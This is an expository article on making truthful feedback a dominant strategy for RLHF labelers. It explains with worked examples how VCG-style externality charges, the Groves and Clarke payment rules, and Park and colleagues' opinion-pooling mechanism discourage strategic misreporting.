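# Making truthful human feedback a dominant strategy by charging labelers for the harm their reports cause others

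## Why a labeler might misreport, and what it means for truth to be a dominant strategy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after first training them on huge amounts of text. The text teaches a model to continue a passage plausibly, but not which of two plausible answers people would prefer. So developers hire people, called labelers, to compare answers, and then adjust the model toward the answers the labelers favour.

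Labelers disagree, but their judgements must be combined to train a single model. This is a bit like an election, and a labeler who cares about the result can sometimes get more of what she wants by exaggerating. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies, among other things, rules that remove the incentive to exaggerate. One of its best-known rules charges each person for the loss her report causes everyone else.

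### From many judgements to one model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, which has three stages. First, developers fine-tune the language model on a small set of good example answers. Next, they show labelers a prompt with two answers, record which one each labeler prefers, and use these choices to fit a reward model, which is a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point because the scores become less reliable as it drifts. Direct preference optimization, a later shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelers' choices.

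The fitting stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If answers $a$ and $b$ have scores $u(a)$ and $u(b)$, a labeler picks $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

Under the formula, a labeler is equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal scores, and she picks an answer that leads by one point about 73% of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so fitting produces one score per answer even when the comparisons come from people with quite different tastes.

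A labeler's report is the feedback she submits, and it need not be a choice between two answers. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose asking for a probabilistic opinion. The labeler spreads a total probability of 1 over the candidate answers to show how much she favours each, so (0.6, 0.4) conveys a mild preference that a simple choice would hide. A report can also be a whole reward function, meaning a score for every possible answer. That is a lot to ask of a person filling in a questionnaire, but it is natural when each participant brings a trained reward model, as in some proposals that Rawat surveys. Whatever the format, the developer sees only the report, and only the labeler knows whether it matches her preference.

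### An exaggeration that pays

Park and colleagues illustrate the problem using two candidate answers. One labeler slightly prefers answer 1, with opinion (0.6, 0.4). All the others favour answer 2, with opinion (0.2, 0.8). The developer combines the opinions with a cautious pooling rule, which takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer, then divides by the sum of those minimums so the results add up to 1.

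| Her report | Minimum for answer 1 | Minimum for answer 2 | Sum | Pooled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), the truth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (13/15, 2/15), a misreport | 0.2 | 2/15 | 1/3 | (0.6, 0.4) |

The fractions come from working backwards from the result she wants. The others fix the minimum for answer 1 at 0.2, but she controls the minimum for answer 2 as long as she reports less than 0.8 for it. If she reports $x$ for answer 2, the pooled opinion gives answer 1 a probability of $0.2/(0.2+x)$. She wants this to equal 0.6, so she reports $x=2/15$. By overstating her case, she gets a pooled opinion identical to her own. The others wanted 0.2 on answer 1, and they get 0.6 instead of the 0.33 they would have got if she had reported honestly.

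She can move the result for a panel of a hundred as easily as for a panel of two, because the minimum is the same however many people share it. This is peculiar to this rule, which is at the extreme end of a family that Park and colleagues study. The plain average belongs to the same family and is much harder for one labeler to move. In a panel of five, answer 1 averages 0.28 if she reports honestly and 0.36 if she reports (1, 0). In a panel of a hundred, the same lie still helps her, but it only raises the average from 0.204 to 0.208.

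Ordinary pairwise choices have the same weakness, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) pointed out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that when the standard fitting stage pools choices from people with different preferences, it ranks answers as a Borda count, an old voting rule, would. In their version, an answer's score is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another candidate answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs picked uniformly at random. Voting theorists already knew that people can gain by misreporting under a Borda count, so the theorem implies that labelers can gain the same way when their choices are used to fit a reward model.

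For example, suppose three labelers rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Answer A beats B three times in five and always beats C, so its average win rate is 0.8. Answer B averages 0.7, so A wins. But if the two labelers who prefer B choose C over A, while answering honestly in every comparison that involves B, A's average drops to 0.6, B's stays at 0.7, and B wins.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat the Borda result as established background. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a labeler can also gain by misreporting under two methods designed for diverse labelers. For one of these methods, they constructed a worst case in which a single strategic labeler ruins the result for the whole group by overstating her preference about a feature of the answers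 that nobody, including her, cares about.

These proofs and constructed cases show that misreporting can benefit a labeler, but not how often labelers do it. To gain from misreporting, a labeler needs a stake in how the model turns out and some idea of how the developer will combine the reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider labelers who want a language model to repeat narratives favourable to their own views. Park and colleagues compare this to online ratings, where people leave extreme scores to pull the average toward their own view.

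### Mechanisms, valuations and externalities

Leonid Hurwicz, whose work began mechanism design in 1960, defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) recounts this definition, which is broad enough to cover markets, votes and labelling projects. When money is involved, it helps to split the rule into an outcome rule, which turns the reports into a result such as a pooled opinion, and a payment rule, which sets what each person pays. The designer announces both before anyone reports.

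A person's valuation is what an outcome is worth to her before payments. In the example above, one could measure it as the negative of the gap between the pooled probability of answer 1 and her own probability for it. The labeler who holds (0.6, 0.4) then has a valuation of −0.27 when she is honest and 0 when she lies.

A labeler's utility is quasi-linear if it equals her valuation minus what she pays. This assumes that the value of a better model and the burden of a payment can be measured on the same scale, and that a given charge lowers her utility by the same amount whatever the outcome and however rich she is.

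Social welfare is the sum of everyone's valuations. The example has five labelers. If she reports honestly, her valuation is −0.27 and each of the other four has −0.13, for a total of −0.8. If she misreports, her valuation rises to 0 but each of the others falls to −0.4, for a total of −1.6. Misreporting therefore raises her own valuation by about 0.27 and lowers social welfare by 0.8.

An externality is the effect of one person's action on others. Here it is the welfare that the others lose because of her report. If she had not reported, the pooled opinion would have been (0.2, 0.8) and the other four would have lost nothing. Her honest report lowers their total welfare by 0.53, and her misreport lowers it by 1.6. Even an honest labeler therefore harms people who disagree with her. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported welfare and charges each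 person her externality.

### Truth as the best report whatever the others do

Write $\theta_i$ for labeler $i$'s true preference, $r_i$ for any other report she could make, and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. Let $x(\cdot)$ be the outcome rule, $c_i(\cdot)$ her payment, and $v_i(x,\theta_i)$ her valuation of outcome $x$. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible (DSIC), or strategyproof, if

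$$v_i\big(x(\theta_i,r_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-c_i(\theta_i,r_{-i})\;\ge\;v_i\big(x(r_i,r_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-c_i(r_i,r_{-i})$$

for every labeler $i$, every true preference $\theta_i$, every misreport $r_i$ and every combination of reports $r_{-i}$ by the others. The left side is her utility from telling the truth and the right side her utility from saying something else. Her true preference $\theta_i$ appears inside the valuation on both sides, because a lie changes the outcome and leaves her tastes alone.

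The final "every" means that truth must be a best report for her whether the others are honest, lying, confused or answering at random. As a dissertation chapter titled *Mechanism Design* puts it, telling the truth is optimal even for someone who already knows what everyone else reported. An and Du define regret as the most that a person could gain by misreporting, and under DSIC it is zero for every combination of reports.

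Economists call truth a weakly dominant strategy when telling it is always at least as good for the labeler as lying, and sometimes better. Suppose five labelers choose between two answers by majority vote. If the other four all vote for the same answer, the fifth labeler's vote changes nothing, so lying does her no harm. If they split two against two, her vote decides, and she does better by voting for the answer she prefers. Weak dominance therefore removes the reward for lying, though in many situations it adds no penalty.

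For RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues write the same inequality without the payment term. They also average both sides, because a labeler's choices under the Bradley–Terry model are partly random.

Two weaker standards often have similar names, and the minimum rule with two labelers shows how they differ from DSIC. Suppose both labelers hold the opinion (0.6, 0.4). If both report it honestly, the pooled opinion is also (0.6, 0.4), and neither can improve on it. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each labeler's report is a best reply to the other's. But if the second labeler reports (0.2, 0.8), the first does better by reporting (13/15, 2/15) than by telling the truth. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, because it is her best report only for some of the reports the other labeler might make.

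Bayesian incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be best on average, given a person's beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming the others are honest. Suppose each of two labelers holds either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.2, 0.8), and each expects the other to share her opinion nine times in ten. Under the minimum rule, a labeler who holds (0.6, 0.4) and reports it truthfully misses her target by 0.27 when the two disagree, for an average miss of 0.03. If she instead reports (13/15, 2/15), she hits her target when they disagree but overshoots to 0.82 when they agree, for an average miss of 0.20. Truthful reporting is also better than her other possible lies, and a similar calculation shows the same for a labeler who holds (0.2, 0.8), so the minimum rule is Bayesian incentive-compatible with these beliefs.

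Now suppose the pooling rule stays the same but the two labelers expect to agree only half the time. For the labeler who holds (0.6, 0.4), honesty gives an average miss of 0.13 and the exaggeration gives 0.11, so she exaggerates. A developer who relies on the Bayesian standard therefore has to know what labelers believe about one another, which could be hard to find out on a contentious topic. With DSIC, the developer doesn't need to know this. But DSIC is harder to achieve, because it must hold for every combination of reports, and that rules out many mechanisms that would pass on average.

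Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) gives the standard argument for why designers can concentrate on truthful mechanisms. The revelation principle states that any outcome some mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by a mechanism that asks people for their preferences and makes telling the truth an equilibrium of the same kind. The new mechanism plays the strategy each person would have used in the original one if she had the preferences she reports, so lying would only make it play a strategy that is no better for her.

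This means that if no truthful mechanism can implement an outcome rule, a cleverer feedback questionnaire can't implement it either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out a gap in the principle, which is that the truthful equilibrium may exist alongside other equilibria with worse outcomes.

### Other reasons for a bad label

A stake in the outcome is only one reason a label might be bad. A labeler may also skim the answers and click at random, or read them carefully and get it wrong. Rawat mentions inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers together, and they may be hard to tell apart in a dataset. But they call for different remedies, and DSIC, as defined here, addresses misreporting by labelers who have a stake in the outcome.

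Economic theory treats lack of effort as a separate problem. Roger Myerson, in a lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018), says that people need suitable incentives both to share private information and to exert hidden effort. The DSIC inequality addresses only the sharing of information. It compares the reports available to someone who already knows her preference $\theta_i$, and it has no term for the work of reading two long answers to find out what that preference is. Schemes that pay labelers for informative reports target effort directly.

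Labelers also make honest mistakes, even when they try to answer well and have nothing to hide. Some of these errors average out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the random errors follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers, the standard fitting stage still ranks the answers by their average value to people (under a mild condition on the shape of the errors). Strategic misreports don't average out this way, because they push the results in a chosen direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate strategy from error in their definition, under which a strategic labeler chooses which reward function to answer from but cannot later flip individual answers.

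Errors that lean one way are a bigger problem, and DSIC does not correct them. A labeler fooled by a confident but false answer prefers it, so she is reporting truthfully when she picks it.

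## The case for charging the harm done to others: the cost, the proof and its conditions

A developer can't fine labelers for exaggerating, because an exaggerated report looks the same as an honest report of a strong preference. The VCG mechanism avoids this problem by charging a labeler only when her report changes the outcome, whether or not she exaggerated. She then pays what the others lose from the change. That amount is calculated from their reports, so she can't lower it by adjusting her own.

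### Auctions, street lamps and divisions of a firm

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) begins with a public agency that buys a commodity from every seller and resells it to every buyer. To find the efficient quantity, the agency needs to know how much each trader would sell or buy at each price, but traders can move the price in their favour by understating these amounts. Vickrey proposed paying a seller, for each successive unit, the price that would have resulted if he had stopped at that unit. No seller could then gain directly by misreporting. Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify the full scheme, because the agency would pay out more than it took in.

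The single-item version is simpler and much better known. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 8. Any bid above 8 wins her the painting for 8. Bidding less than 10 can't lower that price, and it might lose her a purchase worth making. Bidding more than 10 changes the outcome only if it beats a rival bid above 10, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. If the rival's bid is honest, 8 is also the harm she does by winning, because he goes without a painting worth 8 to him.

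To make honest bidding the best strategy, the price must be outside the bidder's control and must also match what the item is worth to the person who would otherwise have had it. Vickrey considered charging the winner the third-highest bid and concluded that people would then bid too high. For example, a bidder who values the painting at 8 and faces bids of 10 and 5 loses if she bids honestly, but if she bids 11, she wins and pays 5.

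Everyone gets the same trained model, just as everyone gets the same street lighting. Economists call such things public goods. When people's bills depend on how much they say they want a public good, they have a reason to understate it and let others pay. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed a two-part charge to fix this. Each person starts with an assigned share of the cost of each unit. Her fixed charge covers the amount the group would buy if she valued each unit at exactly her share. Her variable charge covers any change her report makes to that amount. For each extra unit, she pays its cost minus what the others say it is worth to them.

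Suppose three neighbours are buying street lamps that cost 9 each, and each neighbour's assigned share is 3 per lamp. Two of them together value the first lamp at 10, the second at 7 and the third at 4. If the third neighbour is assumed to value each lamp at her share of 3, the second lamp is worth buying (7 + 3 is more than 9) and the third is not (4 + 3 is less than 9). Her fixed charge is her share of two lamps, which is 6. She can add a third lamp by paying 5, its cost minus the 4 at which the others value it. She does best to ask for it only if it is worth more than 5 to her, which is exactly when the three of them together value it at more than its cost.

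Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, reached a more general form by studying a firm whose head coordinates semi-independent divisions. Each manager keeps the division's profit and may gain by sending the head false information. Paying managers only for correct decisions would require the head to know which decisions were correct. Groves instead proposed paying each manager the profit that the head expects all the other divisions to make, minus a constant. With the division's own profit added, each manager's total rises and falls with the whole firm's profit, and the head doesn't have to check anyone's report.

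Groves proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium among the managers. According to *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979), Groves and Loeb proved in 1975 that honesty is a dominant strategy, and Clarke had earlier proved this for cases where a single number describes each person's preference.

### The outcome rule and the cost

Let $X$ be the set of outcomes that the developer will consider, and let $v_j(x,r_j)$ be the value that labeler $j$'s report places on outcome $x$. The outcome rule chooses the outcome with the highest reported welfare:

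$$x(r)\in\arg\max_{x\in X}\sum_j v_j(x,r_j).$$

Write $W_{-i}(x)=\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(x,r_j)$ for the reported welfare of everyone except labeler $i$. Her externality cost is

$$c_i(r)=\max_{x\in X}W_{-i}(x)-W_{-i}\big(x(r)\big).$$

The first term is the most value the others could get, according to their own reports, if the developer ignored her. The second is the value they get, also according to their reports, from the chosen outcome.

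Suppose three labelers are deciding whether a model should answer in style A or style B. Labeler 1 values A at 5, labelers 2 and 3 value B at 2 each, and each of them values the other style at zero. A wins by 5 to 4. Without labeler 1, B would have won, and the other two would have received a total value of 4 instead of zero. Labeler 1 therefore pays 4 and nets 1. Labelers 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

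The table shows what happens to labeler 1 if she lies, and what would happen if A were worth only 3 to her.

| Her true value for A | Her report | Winner | Her cost | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (truth) | A | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 (truth) | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | A | 4 | −1 |

Given the others' reports, labeler 1 is in effect offered style A at a price of 4. She gets it if she reports more than 4 and doesn't if she reports less, so an honest report gets her A exactly when it is worth more than 4 to her. Reporting 100 instead of 5 would get her the same style at the same price. Labeler 2 can't gain by exaggerating either. She could make B win by reporting 4, but she would then pay 3 for something worth 2 to her.

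A majority vote between the two styles would also be strategyproof, and nobody would have to pay. But it would choose B, worth 4 in total, over A, worth 5. Payments let the developer account for how strongly people feel, because anyone who claims a strong preference risks having to pay.

### Why truth is a dominant strategy

The proof is short. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* and Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* give versions that differ mainly in notation.

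Fix the others' reports at any values, honest or not. Labeler $i$ has the true preference $\theta_i$. Suppose she submits some report $r_i$ and the developer then chooses outcome $x'$. Her utility is her true valuation of $x'$ minus her cost:

$$v_i(x',\theta_i)-\Big[\max_{x\in X}W_{-i}(x)-W_{-i}(x')\Big].$$

Removing the brackets gives

$$v_i(x',\theta_i)+W_{-i}(x')-\max_{x\in X}W_{-i}(x).$$

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so she can't affect it. Her report affects the first two terms only by changing which outcome the developer chooses. She therefore wants the developer to choose the outcome in $X$ that maximises

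$$v_i(x,\theta_i)+W_{-i}(x).$$

The developer maximises $v_i(x,r_i)+W_{-i}(x)$, which uses her report in place of her true preference. If she reports $\theta_i$, this equals her own sum, so the developer chooses the outcome she would have chosen herself. Any other report leads to an outcome for which her sum is the same or lower. This holds whatever the others report, which is the DSIC inequality.

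In the example, labeler 1's sum is 5 + 0 under style A and 0 + 4 under style B. Subtracting the fixed term of 4 leaves her with 1 under A and 0 under B, which matches the first two rows of the table.

The proof does not require the other labelers to be truthful. Suppose labeler 2 misreads the form and reports 4 for style B instead of 2. B now wins by 6 to 5. Labeler 1 still can't improve on reporting 5, because changing the result back would cost her 6. But the developer has chosen the style worth less in total. Accordingly, in Ausubel and Milgrom's theorem, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for each bidder, and the outcome maximises total value when every bidder reports truthfully.

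Vickrey counted saved effort among the main advantages of the second-price auction, because a bidder only has to decide what the item is worth to her and doesn't have to spend time, and perhaps money, studying her rivals.

### The part of the payment that the developer can change

The proof uses only one fact about the term $\max_x W_{-i}(x)$, which is that labeler $i$ can't affect it. The developer can therefore replace it with any function $h_i$ of the others' reports:

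$$c_i(r)=h_i(r_{-i})-W_{-i}\big(x(r)\big).$$

This formula describes the Groves mechanisms. Nisan calls the whole family VCG, but the lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* use that name only for the version with the Clarke pivot rule, $\max_x W_{-i}(x)$.

The choice of $h_i$ does not affect incentives, but it greatly affects who pays whom. If the developer sets it to zero, each labeler receives a payment equal to the others' reported welfare. In the example, labelers 2 and 3 would receive 5 each and labeler 1 would receive nothing, so the developer would pay out 10, whereas under Clarke's rule it collects 4. Labeler 1 would have 5 under style A and 4 under style B, so she would still prefer A by 1.

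Clarke's rule also ensures that no cost is negative, because the cost is the highest value that $W_{-i}$ can take minus its value at one particular outcome.

A truthful labeler also does at least as well as if she had stayed silent and accepted the outcome the developer would choose without her. Let $b$ be that outcome. Her utility is the total welfare of the chosen outcome, counting her true valuation and the others' reports, minus $W_{-i}(b)$. The chosen outcome maximises that total, so the total is at least $v_i(b,\theta_i)+W_{-i}(b)$. Subtracting $W_{-i}(b)$ leaves her with at least $v_i(b,\theta_i)$. If no outcome has a negative value for her, her utility can't be negative either. Economists call this property individual rationality.

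Developers usually pay labelers for their time, and a flat wage can be included in $h_i$. If labeler 1 earns a wage of 10 and owes an externality cost of 4, she takes home 6. The wage doesn't depend on her report, so it doesn't change her incentives.

### What each step of the proof requires

The final step requires the developer to maximise reported welfare exactly. If the developer uses another outcome rule, charging for externalities can create a new reason to lie. In the earlier example of the minimum rule with five labelers, the dissenting labeler's honest report gave her a valuation of −0.27 and harmed the others by 0.53, so her utility after the charge is −0.80. If she pretends to agree with the others, the outcome misses her target by 0.40 and she pays nothing, so her utility is −0.40. The charge stops her from exaggerating but gives her a reason to hide her preference. Training a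 language model only approximates a maximum, so developers can't assume this condition holds.

The same step assumes that the developer fixes the set of outcomes $X$ in advance. Suppose instead that each labeler may veto one style, and that A is worth 3 to labeler 1. If she reports honestly, she gets B and a utility of zero. If she vetoes B, only A is left, so the others' best available outcome is worth 0 instead of 4 and she gets A for free. The developer may still restrict the set, for example by ruling out unsafe styles before asking anyone, as long as the restriction doesn't depend on the reports. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that an auctioneer can likewise impose extra constraints on the allocation without affecting the theory.

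The calculation can also include the developer's own costs, if they are known. Nisan handles the cost of a public project by adding the government as an extra participant with a fixed valuation. If answering in style A costs the developer 0.5, A still wins, by 4.5 to 4, and labeler 1 pays 4.5 instead of 4.

The proof then drops the term the labeler can't affect, which is valid only if that term doesn't depend on her report. An ordinary sealed-bid auction fails this condition because the winner pays her own bid. Suppose the developer charged labeler 1 whatever value she claimed for A. Reporting her true value of 5 would leave her with no net gain, while reporting 4.1 would still beat the others' 4 and leave her with 0.9. She would have to guess the others' total to decide how far to lower her report, and if she guessed too low, A would lose.

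The proof uses quasi-linear utility at the start, when it subtracts the cost directly from the labeler's valuation. Suppose, though, that labeler 1 values A at 5 but has only 3 to spend. If she is honest, she wins A and owes 4, which she can't pay, so she would do better to report 3.

With more than two outcomes, a labeler may have no report that is always best. Suppose she values styles A, B and C at 5, 3 and 0, and paying $c$ lowers her utility by $c^2$. If the others' reports make B free and A cost 1.2, she prefers A, because 5 − 1.44 is more than 3. If they make C free, B cost 1 and A cost 2, she prefers B, because 3 − 1 is more than 5 − 4. She must report a gap between A and B of at least 1.2 to get A in the first case, but at most 1 to get B in the second. No single report meets both requirements, and she has to submit hers without knowing which case she is in.

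In the proof, a labeler's valuation is also written as $v_i(x,\theta_i)$, so it can't depend on what other labelers know. Nisan's chapter calls this the assumption of independent private values, and it fails when one labeler has checked facts that matter to another. Suppose style A is worth 5 to labeler 1 if its answers are accurate and 0 if they aren't, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her average value for A is 2.5. Labeler 2 has checked whether the answers are accurate, and values B at 1 if they are and at 2 if they aren't. Labeler 3 values B at 2 either way, so the others' total for B is 3 when A is accurate and 4 when it isn't. If labeler 1 reports 2.5, B always wins. If she reports 3.5, she gets A only when it is accurate, is charged 3, and nets 2. Truthful reporting is therefore not a dominant strategy here, and neither is this exaggeration, because it works only if labeler 2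 is honest.

Groves assumed that each manager's observations are statistically independent of the other managers' observations, so that no manager could learn anything about her own division from another manager's message.

A labeler can't submit $\theta_i$ unless the form lets her report all of it. Suppose she values three styles at 5, 4 and 0, and the others' reported values for them total 0, 3 and 6, but she can report only her favourite and its value. If she honestly names the first style, the third wins by 6 to 5 and she gets nothing. If she instead names the second style with a value of 4, it wins by 7 to 6, and she pays 3 and nets 1. A form that let her report all three values would have led to the same result without her having to misreport her favourite. The pairwise choices common in RLHF record even less information about her values.

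Finally, the proof holds everyone else's reports fixed while one labeler considers changing hers, so it doesn't cover labelers who coordinate. If labelers 2 and 3 agree to report 6 each for style B, B wins by 12 to 5. Neither pays anything, because B would still have won by 6 to 5 if either one's report were removed. Each gains 2, although neither could have gained by lying alone. Vickrey explicitly assumed that bidders would not collude.

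### Why no other payments will do

With the two styles, a developer who accepts all these conditions but dislikes the charges has almost no other payment rule that gives the same outcomes and keeps truth dominant. Suppose the others' total for B is 4, and labeler 1's value for A could be any number from 0 to 10. To maximise welfare, the developer must choose A whenever her value is above 4. Every report above 4 must cost her the same, since otherwise she would always submit the cheapest of them. The same goes for every report below 4. The payment rule therefore reduces to one number, how much more she pays when A wins than when B wins.

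If a labeler's bill is 4.5 higher under A than under the other style, one who values A at 4.2 will report 3 to avoid paying more than A is worth to her. If the difference is 3.5, a labeler who values A at 3.8 will report 5 to get A for less than it is worth to her. Only a difference of 4, the amount that the others lose, removes both incentives to misreport. The term $h_i$ represents the developer's remaining freedom to add the same sum to her bill under both styles.

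Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that when people might have any valuations at all, Groves payments are the only ones that make truth a dominant strategy under a rule that maximises reported welfare. Holmström showed that this mostly doesn't depend on allowing very strange valuations. The result holds whenever the set of possible valuations is smoothly connected, which roughly means that any valuation in the set can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. Convex sets, which contain every mixture of any two of their valuations, meet this condition. The set of all continuous valuations is one example.

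Holmström's proof extends the reasoning about 4.5 and 3.5. Any payment rule can be written as a Groves payment if $h_i$ is allowed to depend on labeler $i$'s own report, so Holmström has to show that $h_i$ can't depend on it. Truth maximises the sum of her valuation and the others' reported welfare, so a small misreport barely lowers that sum. If $h_i$ had any nonzero slope as her report changed, some small misreport would save her more in payments than it lost her in that sum. The slope must therefore be zero almost everywhere along any smooth path between two valuations. Holmström also showed that $h_i$ can't jump along the path, so it must be constant.

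The theorem can fail when the possible valuations are a few separate points. If labeler 1's value for A could only be 3 or 5, the developer could charge her 4.5 for A. She would pay if her value were 5 and decline if it were 3, so she would be honest in both cases. Holmström also constructed an example with a continuous range of valuations, in which a kink at a single point allows payments outside the Groves family.

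According to *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, Clarke's rule is the only choice left for $h_i$ if nobody may lose by taking part and the developer doesn't want to pay people to participate. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a similar result for auctions in which losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything.

Holmström considered uniqueness bad news because Groves payments have awkward properties, in particular that they need not sum to zero, and restricting people's possible valuations doesn't usually allow other payments. A developer who wants different payments has to give up either the welfare-maximising rule or the dominant-strategy standard. Doing without payments is harder still, since few rules are then strategyproof unless the possible preferences are restricted. Relaxing the standard to Bayesian incentive compatibility allows other payments, and Holmström credits d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet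 with using it to overcome some of the drawbacks. Even then, if people's preferences are suitably independent of one another, each person's expected payment must equal what she would pay on average under some Groves mechanism.

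## The externality cost applied to preference labels

To run a VCG mechanism, a developer needs a fixed set of outcomes and the value each person places on every outcome. Park and colleagues defined both for preference labels in April 2024, in a longer paper that also covers fitting separate reward models to different people. The outcome is the labelers' pooled opinion, which the developer trains the model toward. A labeler's value for that outcome depends only on how far it is from her own opinion.

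### From opinions to charges

Write $t_i$ for labeler $i$'s true opinion, $P_i$ for the opinion she reports, and $p$ for any opinion that the developer might adopt as the pooled one. A distance $d(P_i,p)$ is zero when the two opinions are the same and positive otherwise. The developer announces the distance in advance and pools the reports by choosing the opinion with the smallest total distance to them:

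$$\hat p(P)=\arg\min_{p}\sum_i d(P_i,p).$$

Labeler $i$ then pays

$$c_i(P)=\sum_{j\ne i}d\big(P_j,\hat p(P)\big)-\min_p\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p).$$

This is the extra distance that her report puts between the others and the pooled opinion. Her utility on each question is $-d(t_i,\hat p)-c_i$.

This is the VCG mechanism with distances in place of values.

| VCG mechanism | Version for opinions |
|---|---|
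| Outcome $x$ | Pooled opinion $p$ |
| Labeler $j$'s reported value for it | $-d(P_j,p)$ |
| Choose the outcome with the highest reported welfare | Choose the opinion with the smallest total distance to the reports |
| Charge $\max_x W_{-i}(x)-W_{-i}(x(r))$ | Charge $c_i(P)$, with the terms in reverse order because distances are losses |

Their Theorem 5.1 states that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under these two rules and that the result maximises social welfare. The general VCG proof carries over. It requires a minimum to exist, but the distance $d$ doesn't have to be the same in both directions.

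### Three labelers and two answers

With two candidate answers, an opinion is a single number, the probability assigned to answer 1. Let $d$ be the squared difference between two such numbers. The average of a set of reports minimizes the total squared difference from them, so the developer pools the reports by averaging them.

Suppose labeler 1's true opinion is 0.6 and the other two each report 0.2. Without her, the pooled opinion would be 0.2 and the others would lose nothing. The table shows the outcomes of several reports she could make.

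| Her report | Pooled opinion | Her loss | Her cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 0.6 (truth) | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 0.7 | 0.367 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Without the charge, she would report 1.0 and cut her loss to a quarter of what it is when she reports truthfully. With the charge, reporting 1.0 adds twice as much to her charge as it takes off her loss, so she does better to tell the truth. She also gains nothing by pretending to agree with the others, which was her best move when the developer charged for externalities under the minimum rule.

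Truth must stay best when the others report something else. Suppose they report 0.9 and 0.1. If labeler 1 reports $r$, the pooled opinion is $(r+1)/3$, and her loss is

$$\Big(0.6-\frac{r+1}{3}\Big)^2=\frac{(0.8-r)^2}{9}.$$

Without her, the others would get 0.5, which is 0.4 away from each of them. Working through the squares, her report adds $2\left(\frac{r-0.5}{3}\right)^2$ to their losses. Her total is therefore

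$$T(r)=\frac{(0.8-r)^2+2(r-0.5)^2}{9},\qquad T'(r)=\frac{6r-3.6}{9}.$$

The derivative is zero at $r=0.6$, and the second derivative is positive, so her true opinion is again the best report. Here she could get exactly the result she wants by reporting 0.8, which moves the pooled opinion to 0.6 and her loss to zero. But she would then pay 0.02, three times the total of 0.0067 she bears if she is honest.

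In the choice between two styles of answer, only the labeler who changed the winner paid anything. When the reports are averaged instead, each one moves the result a little, so almost everyone pays. If labeler 1's value is 0.6 and everyone else's is 0.2, each of the others pays 0.009 for pulling the average away from 0.6.

### How much a labeler cares

A labeler in this scheme reports where she would like the pooled opinion to be, but cannot report how much it matters to her. The developer assumes that a given distance between the pooled opinion and a labeler's preferred one harms every labeler equally, measured in the same units as the payments. The main advantage of payments over a vote is that they let the developer weigh how strongly people feel, and Park and colleagues' version gives this up in return for a much shorter form.

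The theorem also depends on the assumption that each labeler's loss equals the squared gap between her opinion and the pooled one. Suppose labeler 1's true opinion is 0.6 and the other two report 0.2, but her loss is three times the squared gap. After accounting for the charge, she prefers a pooled opinion of 0.44, which she gets by reporting 0.92 instead of 0.6.

Now suppose she thinks answer 1 deserves 0.6 but has no stake in the model. She is charged 0.036 for an honest report and gains nothing from it, so her best report is 0.2, the average of the others' reports. If she doesn't know that average, she has a reason to guess it. The charge therefore gives a labeler without a stake a reason to lie, which she didn't have before the developer introduced it.

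### Why infinitely many outcomes are manageable

Park and colleagues first state the VCG mechanism for a finite list of outcomes, with each person bidding on every outcome. This can be impractical. For example, 30 different items can form over a billion bundles, and no known method quickly finds the best way to divide them among bidders in every case.

A labeler doesn't have to bid on every possible pooled opinion. There are infinitely many, and even rounding probabilities over four answers to the nearest percentage point would leave 176,851. She only has to give her own opinion, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities sum to 1. The distance function then determines her value for all the others.

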